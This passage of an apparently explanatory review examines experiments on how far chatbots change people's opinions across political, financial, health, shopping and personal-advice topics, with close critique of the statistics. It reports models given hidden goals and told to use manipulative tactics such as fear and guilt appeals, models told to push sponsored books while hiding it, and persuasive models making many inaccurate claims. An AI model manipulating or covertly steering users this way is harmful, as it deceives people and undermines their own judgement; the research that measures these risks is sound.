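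Scores from GPT-5.5 correlated at .55 and .65 with the two embedding methods, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Matching changes in participants' messages to changes in their own ratings is a harder test. That correlation was significant but modest for GPT-5.5, and not significant for the trained embeddings. A participant could therefore sound much more agreeable by the third message without changing their rating, or argue to the end and then move their rating toward the AI's position.

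### Deriving the two slopes

On average, messages moved 9.26 points towards the chatbot's side from one round to the next. To see whether this differed by topic, the researchers fitted a model that, for a participant with an average prior attitude, comes down to

expressed stance = 38.75 + 9.26 × round + 1.89 × topic − 2.28 × round × topic

Round is −1 for the first message, 0 for the second and 1 for the third. Topic is 1 for surveillance and −1 for social media, a system called effect coding. Under this system 9.26 is the midpoint between the two topics' slopes, and each slope lies 2.28 points to one side of it:

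- political: 9.26 − 2.28 = 6.98 points per round
- non-political: 9.26 + 2.28 = 11.54 points per round

The gap between the slopes is therefore 4.56 points per round, twice the coefficient of −2.28. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 7.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = .001). The same formula gives the expected stance in each message:

| Topic | First message | Second message | Third message | Change per round |
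|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (political) | 33.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 7.0 |
| Social media (non-political) | 25.3 | 36.9 | 48.4 | 11.5 |

These figures come from a model that assumes a steady change, so the real averages may have jumped more in one round than in the other. By the third message, people in the political debate were as close to the chatbot's position as people in the other debate, to within one point. Those in the political debate had moved less because they started 8 points closer to it.

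Both embedding methods also showed slower movement in the political debate, with slopes about 40% as steep as in the non-political one, compared with 60% for GPT-5.5. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the embeddings were much worse at separating the two sides on surveillance than on social media. The chatbot's messages and the participants' opening messages differed by *d* = 1.42 on the social media line but by only 0.37 on the surveillance line. Liu and colleagues standardised the scores within each topic, but this does not remove the extra noise. A measure that barely registers someone's position on surveillance will also register little movement, even when the person has moved a long way.

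### Concessions, counter-arguments and emotion

GPT-5.5 also counted how often people conceded a point and how often they raised a counter-argument. Concessions roughly tripled between the first message and the later ones. People conceded slightly less in the political debate, but this difference was not significant (p = .058).

People raised fewer counter-arguments in the political debate overall (p = .026), but the number rose over the rounds compared with the non-political debate (p = .007). The researchers ran many such tests, and about one in twenty tests on pure noise will give a p-value below .05. None of these differences remained significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. The rise would fit with people becoming more defensive as a political argument goes on, but Liu and colleagues warn against reading anything into these differences.

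Software for detecting emotions found more fear in the messages about surveillance, especially early on. The researchers replaced words such as "surveillance" and "national security" with neutral phrases and ran the software again, and most of the difference remained. This difference may still reflect the subject more than the writers' feelings, since someone can use frightening words while calmly mentioning a terrorist attack.

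The same check greatly changed the results for toxicity, a score for rude or abusive language. The messages about social media had seemed far more toxic than those about surveillance, particularly in the first round. When the researchers replaced the word "stupid", about 90% of the difference between topics disappeared, and so did the decline in toxicity over the rounds. People had been repeating the statement at the start and had then stopped.

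### The American and Chinese labels

Labelling the chatbot Chinese rather than American made no detectable difference to the change in ratings (F = 1.07, p = .302), and people's messages moved towards its position equally fast under either label. Only 10 of the 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, 4 in the American group and 6 in the Chinese group. The evidence that the label did not matter was weaker for surveillance (Bayes factor 3.5) than for social media (Bayes factor 14).

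People did notice the label: before the debate, they rated the Chinese chatbot lower on "human-like trust", which covers good intentions and honesty (*d* = 0.26), but expected it to be equally competent. Liu and colleagues suggest that people treated the chatbot as a tool and could judge its arguments without trusting its motives. The researchers conclude that labels of origin may be weak protection against foreign influence.

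Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, the opinions of those who had thought it competent moved further, while the opinions of those who had thought it sincere and well-meaning moved less. The researchers suggest that a sincere foreign chatbot might seem sincerely committed to its makers' values. They found this pattern after their planned analysis had failed, and they present it as an idea for future research.

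The label comparison has a flaw. The researchers excluded 40 people who could not correctly recall details such as the chatbot's name or country, leaving 181 in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in only about one experiment in twenty, so the memory check may have removed more people from the American group. If so, the two groups may no longer have been fully alike.

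Other labels have had mixed effects. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), people talked to GPT-4o believing it was a human expert, ChatGPT or a layperson. The conversations reduced their confidence in false political beliefs, and the supposed identity did not appear to matter. But *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic policy when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Liu and colleagues suspect that Americans feel more immediate hostility towards the other party than towards a distant rival country. The label could also have mattered more in a debate about trade or Taiwan, where a Chinese company might have an obvious interest.

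### Collective narcissism

Participants who scored higher on collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and that others fail to recognise it, changed their ratings less (p = .028). The scores came from questions about participants' nation, such as whether it deserves special treatment. This was the clearest personal difference in the experiment, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

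People who scored higher on collective narcissism changed their opinions less with both labels, whereas the researchers had expected them to resist the Chinese chatbot in particular. The researchers speculate that such people are generally more defensive about their opinions. Because this analysis combined the two topics, it cannot show whether collective narcissism was linked to more resistance on surveillance than on social media. An equal link would suggest that some people are harder to persuade about anything, not that opinions on political topics are harder to change.

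### What one pair of statements can show

The experiment compared only one political statement with one non-political statement. The surveillance statement is political in the sense that it concerns what government should do, but surveillance has critics in both American parties, so a person can change sides without seeming to desert their own party. A debate on abortion or gun control might have gone differently. The social media statement is also partly political, since governments regulate social media companies. A different pair of statements might have produced a large gap in ratings, or a gap in the opposite direction. The experiment needed more statements of each kind, because adding participants would not solve this problem.

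It also had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, so the rise of 10.4 points is a before-and-after change, and some of it may be drift. Drift is likely because the scale has no midpoint. An undecided person has to choose 40 or 60 and may choose the other ten minutes later, which counts as a change of 20 points.

If more people were undecided about surveillance, extra drift on that topic could also have hidden a weaker effect of the chatbot. Nothing in the results suggests this, but only a control group for each topic could rule it out.

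GPT-4o was also nearly two years old at the time of the experiment. It was polite to everyone, and each conversation lasted only three rounds, so the experiment would not have shown resistance that builds up during a longer argument or in response to a pushier chatbot.

### Why the ratings and the messages might differ

Liu and colleagues think that people approach political debates in "a more guarded style", conceding slowly in writing even while they change their minds. This is plausible, because admitting in writing that the other side is right can be more embarrassing than moving a slider. Their account would also explain why the ratings changed equally.

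The expected scores fit this explanation poorly, though. Reluctance to concede should have left the political group further from the chatbot's position at the end of the debate, but both groups ended in almost the same place, and the political group started closer. The difference in concessions, which would be the most direct sign of reluctance, was small and uncertain.

Another possibility is that people in the political debate had less room to move. If everyone was moving towards 100, the far end of the scale, the political group had about 66 points to go after their first message and the non-political group had about 75. That difference is much too small to explain why the political group moved 40% less. But if a polite debate tends to bring people towards the middle, the relevant distances are those to 50, which were about 16 and 25 points. That difference of about a third would explain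 most of the gap.

The wording of the statements may explain why the starting points differed. An opponent of "some" surveillance can easily begin by accepting that the police may watch a terrorist suspect with a judge's permission, which already sounds like partial agreement. "Social Media Makes People Stupid" lends itself to a blunter opening. A supporter might repeat it in the first message and then retreat to saying that social media shortens people's attention, without changing their mind much. GPT-5.5 would score that retreat as a large movement towards the chatbot's side. The toxicity scores are consistent with this explanation, since they show that people used the word "stupid" mostly at the start.

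The ratings and the messages may also be consistent with each other. The researchers found a significant topic gap on only one measure, but they did not test whether the two gaps differed, which is the mistake Gelman described. The six-step scale is coarse, so a small gap in the same direction could have gone undetected.

Asking people for a private rating after every message would show whether they changed their minds before admitting it. The experiment appeared only in the summer of 2026, and no one seems to have published a replication or reply yet.

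## Money, health, shopping and personal advice

Liu and colleagues compared one political statement with one non-political statement, without a control group. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied three kinds of topic, each with a control group. Their 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed more people's beliefs about policies and investments than reading one-sided cards did. For supplements, the conversation added little, and one version did worse than the cards.

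### A policy, two funds and two supplements

The researchers ran nine experiments, one for each kind of topic in each country. About a third of the participants read cards, and the rest exchanged at least five messages with the model.

In the policy task, a computer gave each person one of three policies from their own country. The policies included ending federal funding for the broadcasters NPR and PBS in the US and withdrawing tax breaks from private schools in the UK.

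In the finance task, people divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between two funds the researchers had invented. In the American and British versions, one fund held the world's 500 largest companies. The other held young companies in fields such as robotics and space exploration, and could lose a quarter of its value or more in a bad year.

In the health task, people chose a health concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented supplements for it. For sleep, one tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects.

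The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour the riskier fund. Under "explicit steering", its instructions also included specific manipulative tactics to use. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions included no tactics and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information.

Each person counted towards only one measure of belief, depending on where they started. Those who started on the side opposite the model's "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who started neutral or on the model's side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80.

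Afterwards, people could commit in principle by signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money from a bonus by donating it to a campaign group, putting it into their investment strategy, or exchanging it for a few days' supply of the supplement. The campaign groups and the funds were fictitious, which the researchers told everyone at the end.

### Which topic moved most

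The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards. A value of 1 means the conversation and the cards worked equally well, and a dagger (†) marks values that do not differ significantly from 1.

| Measure | Steering | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
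| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79† |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20† | 1.07† |
| Commitment in principle | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16† | 1.05† |
| Money committed | Explicit | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |
| Money committed | Non-explicit | 1.25† | 1.38 | 1.02† |

Finance has the highest odds ratios for both measures of belief and for money, and policy has the highest for commitments in principle. Health has the lowest on every measure, so politics is not the most resistant topic on any of them.

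Akbulut and colleagues compared the chatbot with the cards separately for each kind of topic, but their published confidence intervals also allow a rough test of the differences between topics. For flips under explicit steering, the finance odds ratio is about 1.6 times the policy odds ratio (95% interval roughly 1.1 to 2.4), and the policy odds ratio is about 1.5 times the health odds ratio (roughly 1.0 to 2.1). Chance does not easily explain either difference.

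The gaps in commitments are smaller, and chance could explain them. The chatbot significantly increased petition signing but not donations, and it significantly increased investing but not requests to see an adviser. These results don't establish that conversations affect some of these actions more than others because, as Gelman described, the difference between a significant effect and a non-significant one may not itself be significant.

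### How much depended on the cards

An odds ratio can be high because the chatbot did well or because the cards did badly. The published counts show how often each happened:

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
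| Finance belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Under explicit steering, people were less likely to change sides on a policy (49%) than on a supplement (55%), although policy has the higher odds ratio. The supplement cards had already changed the minds of 46% of the people who could flip, which left the chatbot less to add. For strengthened beliefs, finance has by far the highest odds ratio but the lowest share of people whose beliefs grew stronger, because the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17%. The ranking of topics therefore depends on whether it measures how many people end up on the chatbot's side or how much the chatbot adds to reading.

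The cards also differed by topic. Policy cards claimed to summarise opinions from Google searches, and finance cards gave the views of analysts. Health cards were invented reviews, supposedly from focus groups, with headings such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!". Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards more appealing.

Gemini also seems to have discussed health poorly. Under non-explicit steering, people rated its knowledge of supplements 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for funds and 4.3 for policies, and they found it more repetitive on supplements. The researchers suspect that safeguards on health topics kept the model close to the text in its instructions. If so, the low odds ratios reflect Gemini's performance more than how firmly people hold opinions on health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement, reported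 the weak result on health and concluded that success on one kind of topic does not predict success on another. Its advice to test each topic separately is sensible whichever explanation is right.

### Nobody had an opinion about the funds

These results are hard to read as a comparison of politics with money, mainly because nobody could already have an opinion of an invented fund. Many Americans have spent years forming a view of NPR, but participants in the finance task had read only a few lines about each fund before they gave their first answer. The two tasks therefore differed in the strength of prior attitudes as well as in topic, and the Bayesian formula predicts a bigger shift on the funds even if people treat political and financial arguments the same way.

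The lack of a prior attitude cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers had invented the supplements too. If novelty alone made people easy to persuade, the chatbot should also have had a large advantage on supplements, unless novelty helped the cards just as much. An experiment could separate the effect of prior attitudes from that of the topic by using an obscure policy and a financial choice people have already made, such as where they keep their pension.

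The money commitments also differed in risk. Donors were certain to lose what they gave, while people in the American and British versions of the finance task staked an extra $1 or £1 that could double, stay the same or fall by half. Unsurprisingly, 52% of the people who read cards staked money, while 12% donated and 10% paid for a supplement.

King wrote that DeepMind was looking for an ethical way to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people "might be more susceptible to influence". Attitude strength predicts that people would be less susceptible when discussing such beliefs. This study provides no evidence either way because it did not compare people with strong and weak views on the same topic.

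### Differences between countries

Indian participants differed significantly from Americans in all 12 comparisons (four measures for each of three kinds of topic) and from Britons in 10. Britons and Americans differed significantly in only five. On policies and supplements, Indians strengthened their beliefs less often than the other two groups but were more willing to commit themselves, both in principle and with money.

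These comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, so they do not show that the chatbot was more persuasive in one country than in another. People in some countries changed their views or acted more readily in the experiment as a whole, perhaps because they are more willing to sign petitions in general.

British and American participants differed significantly on both measures of belief when the topic was a policy, and on neither when it was a fund or a supplement. The two groups saw the same funds but had only one of their three policies in common, a proposal to let the police use live facial recognition. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the policies than to the people.

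### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies. They limited this analysis to the policy task because they had checked the scoring model's accuracy only on that kind of conversation. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging outsiders.

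Explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as non-explicit steering, but the outcomes were almost the same. On policies, 49% of people flipped under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, and the shares who strengthened their beliefs were 56% and 55%. Neither difference was significant.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These tactics were not assigned at random, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a person was already refusing to change their mind. The researchers also did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. The scoring model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of borderline ones.

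Instructions to manipulate did help on supplements, where 55% of people changed their minds under explicit steering, compared with 41% under non-explicit steering. Without a count of the tactics in those conversations, it is impossible to tell whether this was because of guilt and fear or because the longer instructions made Gemini's replies livelier. People did rate Gemini as more knowledgeable under explicit steering.

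### AI summaries of health searches

People have prior attitudes to real health controversies. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) used four of them in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Their experiment tested a static page, not a conversation, and measured how familiar people were with each issue.

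In an April 2025 experiment, 2,004 Americans each saw an imitation page of 12 search results on one topic. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Four groups also saw a summary of about 100 words written by GPT-4o. It mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. A fifth group saw no summary.

The summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale than no summary did, and the summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. These effects equal about 7.5 and 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The summaries of harms also moved people's intentions and support for related policies by about a third of a point in the expected direction. The summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either, though the difference between the two kinds of summary was not significant.

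Everything in the summaries was already on the page, so they could influence people only by selecting some points and making them easier to notice. A reader who skipped the results on childhood allergies might have first read that claim about raw milk in the summary. Both groups spent about the same time on the page.

Familiarity reduced the influence of the summaries of benefits. Each extra step on a six-point familiarity scale cut their effect on attitudes by 0.19 points, about half the average effect (p = .003), and their effect on intentions fell similarly. Familiarity made no significant difference to the effect of the summaries of harms on attitudes. The results for benefits are what one would expect if people resist arguments because they have heard them before, but that explanation should also apply to harms.

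The result is limited evidence about resistance for two reasons. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced the rating. Familiarity is also different from a firm opinion, since someone can know a lot about sweeteners without caring about them. Xu and colleagues did not focus on differences between the four issues. Comparing them would be useful because fluoridation is a government decision as well as a health question, while a person can give up sweeteners on their own.

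### Sponsored books

Companies already pay to influence people who use AI tools. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to the desktop version of its AI search summaries in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. It is simpler to test whether a chatbot can sell things than whether it can change opinions, because researchers can watch what people choose.

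In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, and the others each talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

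| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

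The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. About 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance, so the chat format added little. The instruction to persuade made the difference, and results did not vary significantly between the five models.

The models often promoted sponsored books by making the alternatives look dull. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they added warnings and reservations to their descriptions of the others. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the models used these tactics more. The models chose their own tactics, however, so this association does not prove that the tactics caused the choices. The models rarely made outright false claims.

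Telling a model to hide its intentions made it less persuasive, because it contrasted the books less sharply. It still persuaded far more people than placement alone did, and few of them noticed.

The labels reduced the influence of persuasion surprisingly little, by about a sixth when measured from the neutral chatbot's 26.8%. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested on political topics roughly halved attitude change. Persuasion knowledge predicts the opposite, that warnings should affect shoppers more. The wording may explain the difference, since a "Sponsored" label describes a book, while the political warnings described how the chatbot itself might behave.

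The effect of the labels is also uncertain. The reduction of 5.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7, so the labels may have had no effect or may have cut sales of sponsored books by 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so people were not randomly assigned to a version.

After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had created real conviction, since people would otherwise have abandoned the books they had been talked into. But most people in every group preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so their preferences among the books were probably weak from the start. Choosing among unfamiliar novels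 is also very different from holding a lifelong view on abortion.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups with persuasive chatbots. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share barely changed in the search group. The labelled group's share fell as much as the others', even though its labels had already identified the sponsored books.

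Buyers may be able to avoid most sponsored recommendations by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* tested 12 models that were instructed to favour sponsored products. Adding a short request for a table to the user's prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. The test involved no human buyers, however, and a person has to suspect a sales pitch before thinking to use this defence.

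### Advice that people asked for

In the experiments on policies, funds and search summaries, researchers chose a position in advance and measured movement towards it. The book buyers had asked for help, but the chatbot still had a product to sell. Someone who asks how to deal with a difficult manager, by contrast, wants a recommendation, may have no opinion for the chatbot to oppose, and would get different advice if they described a different problem. Following such advice is not evidence that their opinion changed, so a high rate of following it does not mean that personal beliefs are easier to change than political ones.

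The largest trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample and had them talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

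In the control group, whose members had chatted about their interests, 59.5% also followed the advice they received, so many suggestions are evidently easy to follow. The 16-point difference between the groups is a better guide to what the personal conversations added, although the two groups received different kinds of advice. The trial relied on participants' own reports, and it does not show how many would have called a doctor or updated their CV anyway.

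People also followed advice on serious matters. Among those who described their problem as very serious, 62% reported following the advice, and the rate was also above 60% for advice that a scoring model rated as high-stakes. People were more likely to follow advice about health (73.0%) than about careers (64.8%), with relationships in between. That ranking differs from the one for supplements, where Gemini had the least success with health. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o was helping people with their own problems, while Gemini had a hidden goal of promoting a product. People also chose their own topics in the British trial, so those who discussed health may have differed from those who discussed careers.

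Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to the background and questionnaire answers of randomly chosen participants. This raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Following the advice did not make people lastingly happier than the control group, and discussing a personal problem temporarily lowered their well-being.

A single conversation may not capture how people come to rely on a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The model had access to earlier conversations with one group, questionnaire answers from another, and no information about the third. People's views of how competent, useful and close to them the model was depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, although the two kinds of personalisation led to differences in how receptive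 people were to advice. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the changes over the five days can't be compared with changes in people who didn't.

People do not accept whatever a chatbot advises. Landes and colleagues (2026), cited by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, ran an experiment on moral advice in which they varied the quality of the reasons an AI system gave. Few people took the advice when the reasons were bad.

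## How much persuasion varies among policy issues

Some policy opinions change more easily than others. In an American experiment from 2024, written arguments about veterans' healthcare changed people's views much more than arguments about affirmative action did. Akbulut and colleagues used three policies in each country to represent politics, and Liu and colleagues used a single statement. Any gap between a political topic and an everyday one has to be judged against the differences among policy issues.

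### How far ten issues differed

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to one of ten policy issues. Most participants read a message of 150 to 250 words written by a person or by one of 24 language models, while a control group gave their opinions without reading one. A message from a model of average size moved people by an estimated 5.77 points on average, and the standard deviation among issues was 2.32 points. This estimate of variation is still useful, but the experiment is a poor guide to what chatbots can do now, because nobody had a conversation and the most advanced models were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

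If the effects on many such issues follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the issues would have an effect between 3.5 and 8.1 points, and 19 in 20 would have one between 1.2 and 10.3. Two issues picked at random would differ by 2.6 points on average, nearly half the size of the average effect. So if an experiment found a 2.6-point gap between one policy and one everyday topic, such as a tax and a brand of toothpaste, that gap would be no larger than the average gap between two policies. A finding of no difference could also mislead, because people might be unusually easy to persuade on the chosen policy. Its effect could then match that of the everyday topic even if the effects for policies in general do not.

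The estimate of the spread among issues is rough because there were only ten, and its 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 4.4 points. If the true spread were 1.2 points, nearly every issue would have an effect between 3.4 and 8.1 points. If it were 4.4 points, messages on some issues would have no effect or backfire. The spread among individual messages was 3.42 points, so the choice of message probably mattered at least as much as the choice of issue.

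The differences among issues may reflect more than resistance, since better arguments may have been available for the messages about veterans, or readers may have had more room to shift their opinions on that issue. The researchers expected people to be more open to persuasion on issues that get less attention, as the theory of information saturation predicts, but they based this on earlier research and did not test it.

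### Hundreds of issues in one average

The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, covered 707 issues. (These figures are from the 2025 preprint; *Science* published the study that December.) To expand on the first ten issues, the researchers collected 611 topics from the website of the pollster YouGov. They had GPT-4o remove topics that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain, or about named individuals. They then added 360 positions, half leaning left and half leaning right, on subjects such as mortgage rates and public-sector strikes. After a final check by hand, 697 issues remained.

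A conversation moved people by 9.4 points on average across the conditions tested, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the model's position. Because there were many issues, the overall average does not depend on a few unusual policies. The main article reports averages across issues and does not rank the issues.

A simple ranking of issues would be misleading in any case, because nearly 77,000 people spread over 697 issues is only about 110 people per issue. Suppose half of them talked to the model, and people's final answers had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for their first answers. The standard error for one issue would be 20 × √(1/55 + 1/55), or 3.8 points. Even if the true effect were 9.4 points on every issue, about one issue in 20 would appear to have an effect below 2 or above 17. Many issues would therefore be at the top or bottom of the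 ranking by chance. The 2024 experiment avoided this problem by estimating how much of the spread between issues was due to chance and removing that part.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured several other influences on persuasion:

- Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written.
- A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and an August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.
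- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model predicted a gain of 1.6 points.
- Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.
- Having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify.

If persuasion varied as much among policy issues in these conversations as it did in the 2024 experiment, the choice of issue would matter about as much as that last technique. The variation could well be larger in conversations, because their effects are larger overall.

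### The direction of the argument

How much people resist an argument may also depend on whether it supports or opposes a policy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, studied this with 19,145 Americans and seven models on two issues: a $15 minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that states charge their residents.

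In their first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots increased the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with a group who watched an unrelated video. A campaign video on tuition increased that share by 13.5 points. Chatbots increased the share who opposed the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The wage video failed to play, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a result from an earlier experiment.

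Opinions on immigration seem easier to change than opinions on wages in these results, but the chatbots argued for the liberal position on immigration and the conservative position on wages. In a second experiment, in November 2025, newer models argued against the position each of the 6,157 participants already held. The table gives the effects in percentage points of people.

| Model | Immigration, both directions | Minimum wage, both directions | Arguing for a policy | Arguing against a policy |
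|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

The two issues differed by less than 3 points for every model when the effects of arguing for and against the policy were averaged. Arguing for the policy, which was the liberal side on both issues, worked about twice as well as arguing against it. Much of the apparent difference between issues in the first experiment may therefore have come from which side the models argued.

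The standard errors suggest that whether the AI argued for or against a policy mattered mainly on immigration. Claude's standard error was 12.1 points on immigration and 1.4 on the minimum wage. The standard error of an average of two strongly differing estimates is roughly half the gap between them. Claude's average of 19.3 points on immigration therefore probably combines an effect of about 31 points when it argued for the tuition policy with one of about 7 when it argued against it, a difference that a single figure for resistance on immigration would hide.

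The experiment doesn't explain the contrast. The chatbot always argued against the participant's view, so only opponents of the tuition policy heard arguments for it. Chen and colleagues note that the models may be better at arguing for liberal positions, that people with conservative positions may be easier to persuade, or that Prolific may attract an unusual set of conservatives. The difference could also be specific to these two issues.

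### Taxes, guns, immigration and police

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared four topics within the same group of people. It first asked 43 models how they would vote on bills, court cases and survey questions, and found that a model could lean left on one topic and right on another. The experiment then used the most conservative and most liberal models on each topic.

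In the experiment, 1,523 Americans considered four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, a computer randomly assigned them either to talk for three minutes with a model that leaned one way, leaned the other way or was balanced, or to have no conversation. The researchers told some of the leaning models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic. Everyone then said whether they supported or opposed each proposal.

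Models that merely stayed on topic had no detectable effect on opinions, whether they leaned conservative or liberal. Telling the models to argue widened the gap between people who talked to a conservative-leaning model and those who talked to a liberal-leaning one by 10.6 percentage points.

Aldahoul and colleagues also reported how far people moved towards the model's side on each topic:

| Topic | Odds ratio | p-value |
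|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 1.68 | .0004 |
| Gun control | 1.46 | .007 |
| Immigration | 1.45 | .013 |
| Police | 1.23 | .13 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model's leaning made no difference. Each figure compares people whose model leaned conservative with people whose model leaned liberal, so it combines the effects of both leanings. If the two effects were equally strong, the 1.68 for taxes would be about 1.3 for each. The figures also cover both models told to argue and models that behaved naturally, so they understate the effect a model told to argue can have.

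Police is the only topic without a significant effect, but this is weak evidence that opinions on policing are especially resistant. As Gelman's example showed, the topics have to be compared with each other. In a rough calculation from the published p-values, the odds ratio for taxes is 1.4 times the one for police, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.0. If all four topics had the same true effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time.

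The researchers call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. Each topic had only two proposals, and different models argued about different topics. Opinions on taxes may therefore be no easier to change than opinions on other topics. The tax proposals may have been easier to argue about, or the models assigned to them may have been more persuasive.

One result that did remain significant after correction was that people's opinions moved less when the model argued against their own party's side. The researchers had predicted equal movement and had seen no such pattern in their pilot. They advise treating the result as a finding to replicate.

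### More facts, less accuracy

Experiments in Britain by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest one reason why issues might differ. The researchers randomly assigned the models eight styles of persuasion, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and questions that drew out the listener's views before arguing. The most persuasive style, which was to supply facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views first both did worse than the simple instruction.

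The researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims. Styles with more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The correlation was .76, but with only eight styles the interval was wide, from .05 to .99. Across all the conditions in the experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion.

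More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of claims across the experiments as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

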